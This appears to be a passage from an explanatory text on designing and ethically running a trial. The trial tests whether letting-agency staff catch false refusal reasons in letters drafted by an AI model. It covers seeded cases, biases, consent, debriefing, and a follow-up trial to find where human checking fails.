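Asking people whether they notice things makes them notice more. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) acknowledges that the museum practitioners interviewed about AI in its four waves may have paid more attention to it because they knew the researchers would return each year. A daily question such as "Did any letter bother you today?" would have the same effect on letting agents, who would object to more letters, both sound and false, after they were first asked. The investigator therefore saves the questions for the last afternoon. The comment box might also prompt people, so the investigator can leave it off the screens of half the agents in each group and compare the letters sent with and without it.

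People also make less effort when little depends on the result. One programmer in the coding experiment said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that he would have checked more in a serious one. A bonus of a few cents per correct letter wouldn't solve this, since it would mainly show how people respond to a small payment. Putting the seeded cases in the agents' normal queue is better, because the applicants will seem as real as any others. The investigator can then compare the time agents spend on each letter with the previous month's records. If they have become much quicker, they may have stopped taking the letters seriously.

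The people who take part may not resemble those the manager wants to know about. Programmers who rated themselves as beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, while intermediate programmers resolved 39% and advanced ones 57%. The results would have been very different if the experiment had recruited only one of these groups. Experience with AI agents was not reliably linked to success. At the agency, the most conscientious staff may be the first to volunteer. The investigator should invite everyone, compare the experience and past complaints of those who accept and those who refuse, and limit his conclusions to people like those he tested. He can't say much about newcomers if only eight take part.

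When faults are too common, people start to look for them, as the programmer who suspected a trap did. In the agency's trial, this would show up as a catch rate that rises over the ten days, or as runs of catches because finding one false reason makes the agent suspicious of the next few letters. Thirty faults in 400 letters should be rare enough to avoid most of this. If it isn't, the investigator can halve the number of seeded cases to ten per agent. That would require only 13 agents per group instead of 11, because cases from the same person give much of the same information.

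People may also miss a false reason simply because the evidence against it is hard to find. In the coding experiment, programmers resolved 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another, a difference that piloting hadn't revealed. If the hard task had involved dishonesty and the easy one arithmetic, a reader might have wrongly concluded that people are blind to dishonesty. The ten letters with wrong dates guard against this mistake, provided that wrong dates and false reasons are equally easy to find. The investigator checks this beforehand with people from outside the agency. All three groups also get the same cases, so a hard case can't make the assistant look worse than the alternatives.

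Finally, the agency may replace the assistant before anyone reads the results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that ethical review, the experiment and its interpretation could take weeks to months, while AI systems keep changing. An update during the trial would be worse, because the results would mix agents' checks of two different versions. The investigator should keep the assistant on one version for the ten days and save every draft.

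The investigator can also use the saved cases to test a replacement assistant. Suppose the old assistant gave a false reason in 10 of every 100 ordinary refusals, and agents corrected 36% of those errors. They would let 6.4 through. If the new version gives a false reason in only 2 of 100, agents who correct the same share would let through about 1.3. The investigator can measure the new version's error rate in an afternoon by running the old files through it. The agents' correction rate is less certain, because they may check less carefully when mistakes are rarer. A short repeat of the trial with a dozen agents would show a large change in that rate but miss a small one.

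### The ethics of seeding

Nobody outside the agency should be worse off because of the trial. A false refusal can't hurt the invented applicants, but real applicants could wait longer while agents deal with invented cases. The agency should reduce each agent's workload by about three letters a day to make up for this.

Real refusals raise a harder problem, because agents keep sending them during the trial and the investigator already suspects that some contain false reasons. He can't ethically just count those letters. Each day he reads a random sample of the real letters before they are sent, corrects any false reasons, and stops the trial if he finds more than a preset number. The letters he doesn't read are probably no worse than those the agency was sending before, but the agency now has grounds to doubt them. If the trial confirms the problem, the agency should contact the applicants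 concerned.

The staff should know that they are taking part in research. Before the trial, the investigator tells all forty agents that sometime in the next three months he will add invented applications to their work and study the letters that result. He also explains how AI is involved and that the software will log what they do. He doesn't tell them the dates or that he is interested in false reasons, since knowing either would spoil the test. Withholding the purpose is mild deception, and the guidelines for AI trials require an ethics board to approve any deception and the researchers to debrief participants afterwards.

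Consent means little if people are afraid to refuse. The manager decides who gets promoted, so she shouldn't collect the consent forms, learn who declined, or see anyone's individual results. The investigator keeps the names and gives her only group figures, with no separate figures for branches so small that she could guess who was who.

The agency must promise in writing not to use the results for discipline, because agents who agreed to help with research have not agreed to an inspection. The promise also makes the results more accurate, because agents who feared for their jobs would check every letter with unusual care and deny having noticed anything they let pass. The promise has to include an exception for serious harm to real people, such as when an agent turns applicants away because of their race. The investigator should explain this exception before anyone consents, so that he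 doesn't have to invent one when he finds such a case.

The debriefing takes place within a few days of the last letter. The investigator explains what he was testing, shows each agent their own results in private, and lets them withdraw their data. Some will be embarrassed, so it helps to tell them how common the mistake was. The guidelines also suggest offering AI access to the group that worked without it, but that would be a doubtful benefit if the trial had shown that the assistant makes letters less honest.

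### Confirming the failure point

The trial suggests that agents in the AI group fail mainly because they don't notice false reasons. But some of them may have noticed and kept quiet, in which case the formula would count their failures at the wrong stage. A second trial can settle this by giving everyone the assistant and changing one step at a time.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers build "strategic points of friction" into AI agents to help people oversee them. Such a change could easily affect several stages. Showing Farrow the landlord's email beside the draft would make him more likely to notice the false reason, but it would also save him five minutes of searching for the true one. If the results improved, the researchers couldn't tell which effect had helped.

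The second trial therefore uses three versions of the screen. In one group's version, a line beside each reason shows whether the landlord's emails support it. The line doesn't give the true reason, so correcting the letter takes as long as before. Another group has no such line, but when an agent marks a reason as false, the software finds the true one and inserts it. The comparison group sees a line of the same length that gives only the date of the landlord's last email.

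The investigator writes down what each explanation predicts before the trial starts. Suppose the line about support makes agents notice every false reason, and the automatic correction raises the rate of acting to 0.90, the level of agents who worked without AI. If the first trial was right, the comparison group's rate of noticing is 0.50 and its rate of acting is 0.80. If agents instead noticed as often as those without AI but stayed silent, the rates are 0.80 for noticing and only 0.50 for acting. Both explanations fit the original result of 0.36, but the first predicts a much larger gain from the line about support, and the second predicts a much larger gain from the automatic correction.

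| What agents get | If they fail to notice | If they notice but stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the last email | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Line about support | 1.00 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 | 1.00 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 |
| Automatic correction | 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.405 | 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.648 |

The forty original agents can't take part because they learned in the debriefing what to look for, so the investigator needs another agency that uses the same assistant. He should also allow for agents who overlook the line. If the line raised noticing only to 0.80, the share of true reasons would be 0.576, and detecting that rise would take 20 agents per group. That trial couldn't detect the small gain from automatic correction in the middle column, which would take 439 agents per group. But it could rule out the large gain in the last column, which is enough to distinguish the explanations.

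If the new line leads agents to correct many more false reasons, and they object to sound ones no more often than before, the investigator has confirmed the failure point and found a fix.

If neither change helps much, the agents may be failing at judging, even though 90% of them gave the right answer in the first trial's interviews. People who tell an investigator that an applicant deserves the truth may still see a false reason as ordinary politeness when they are at work. The next version of the screen could leave noticing and effort as they were and add one sentence to each letter's file, saying what the applicant is likely to do if she believes the reason given.
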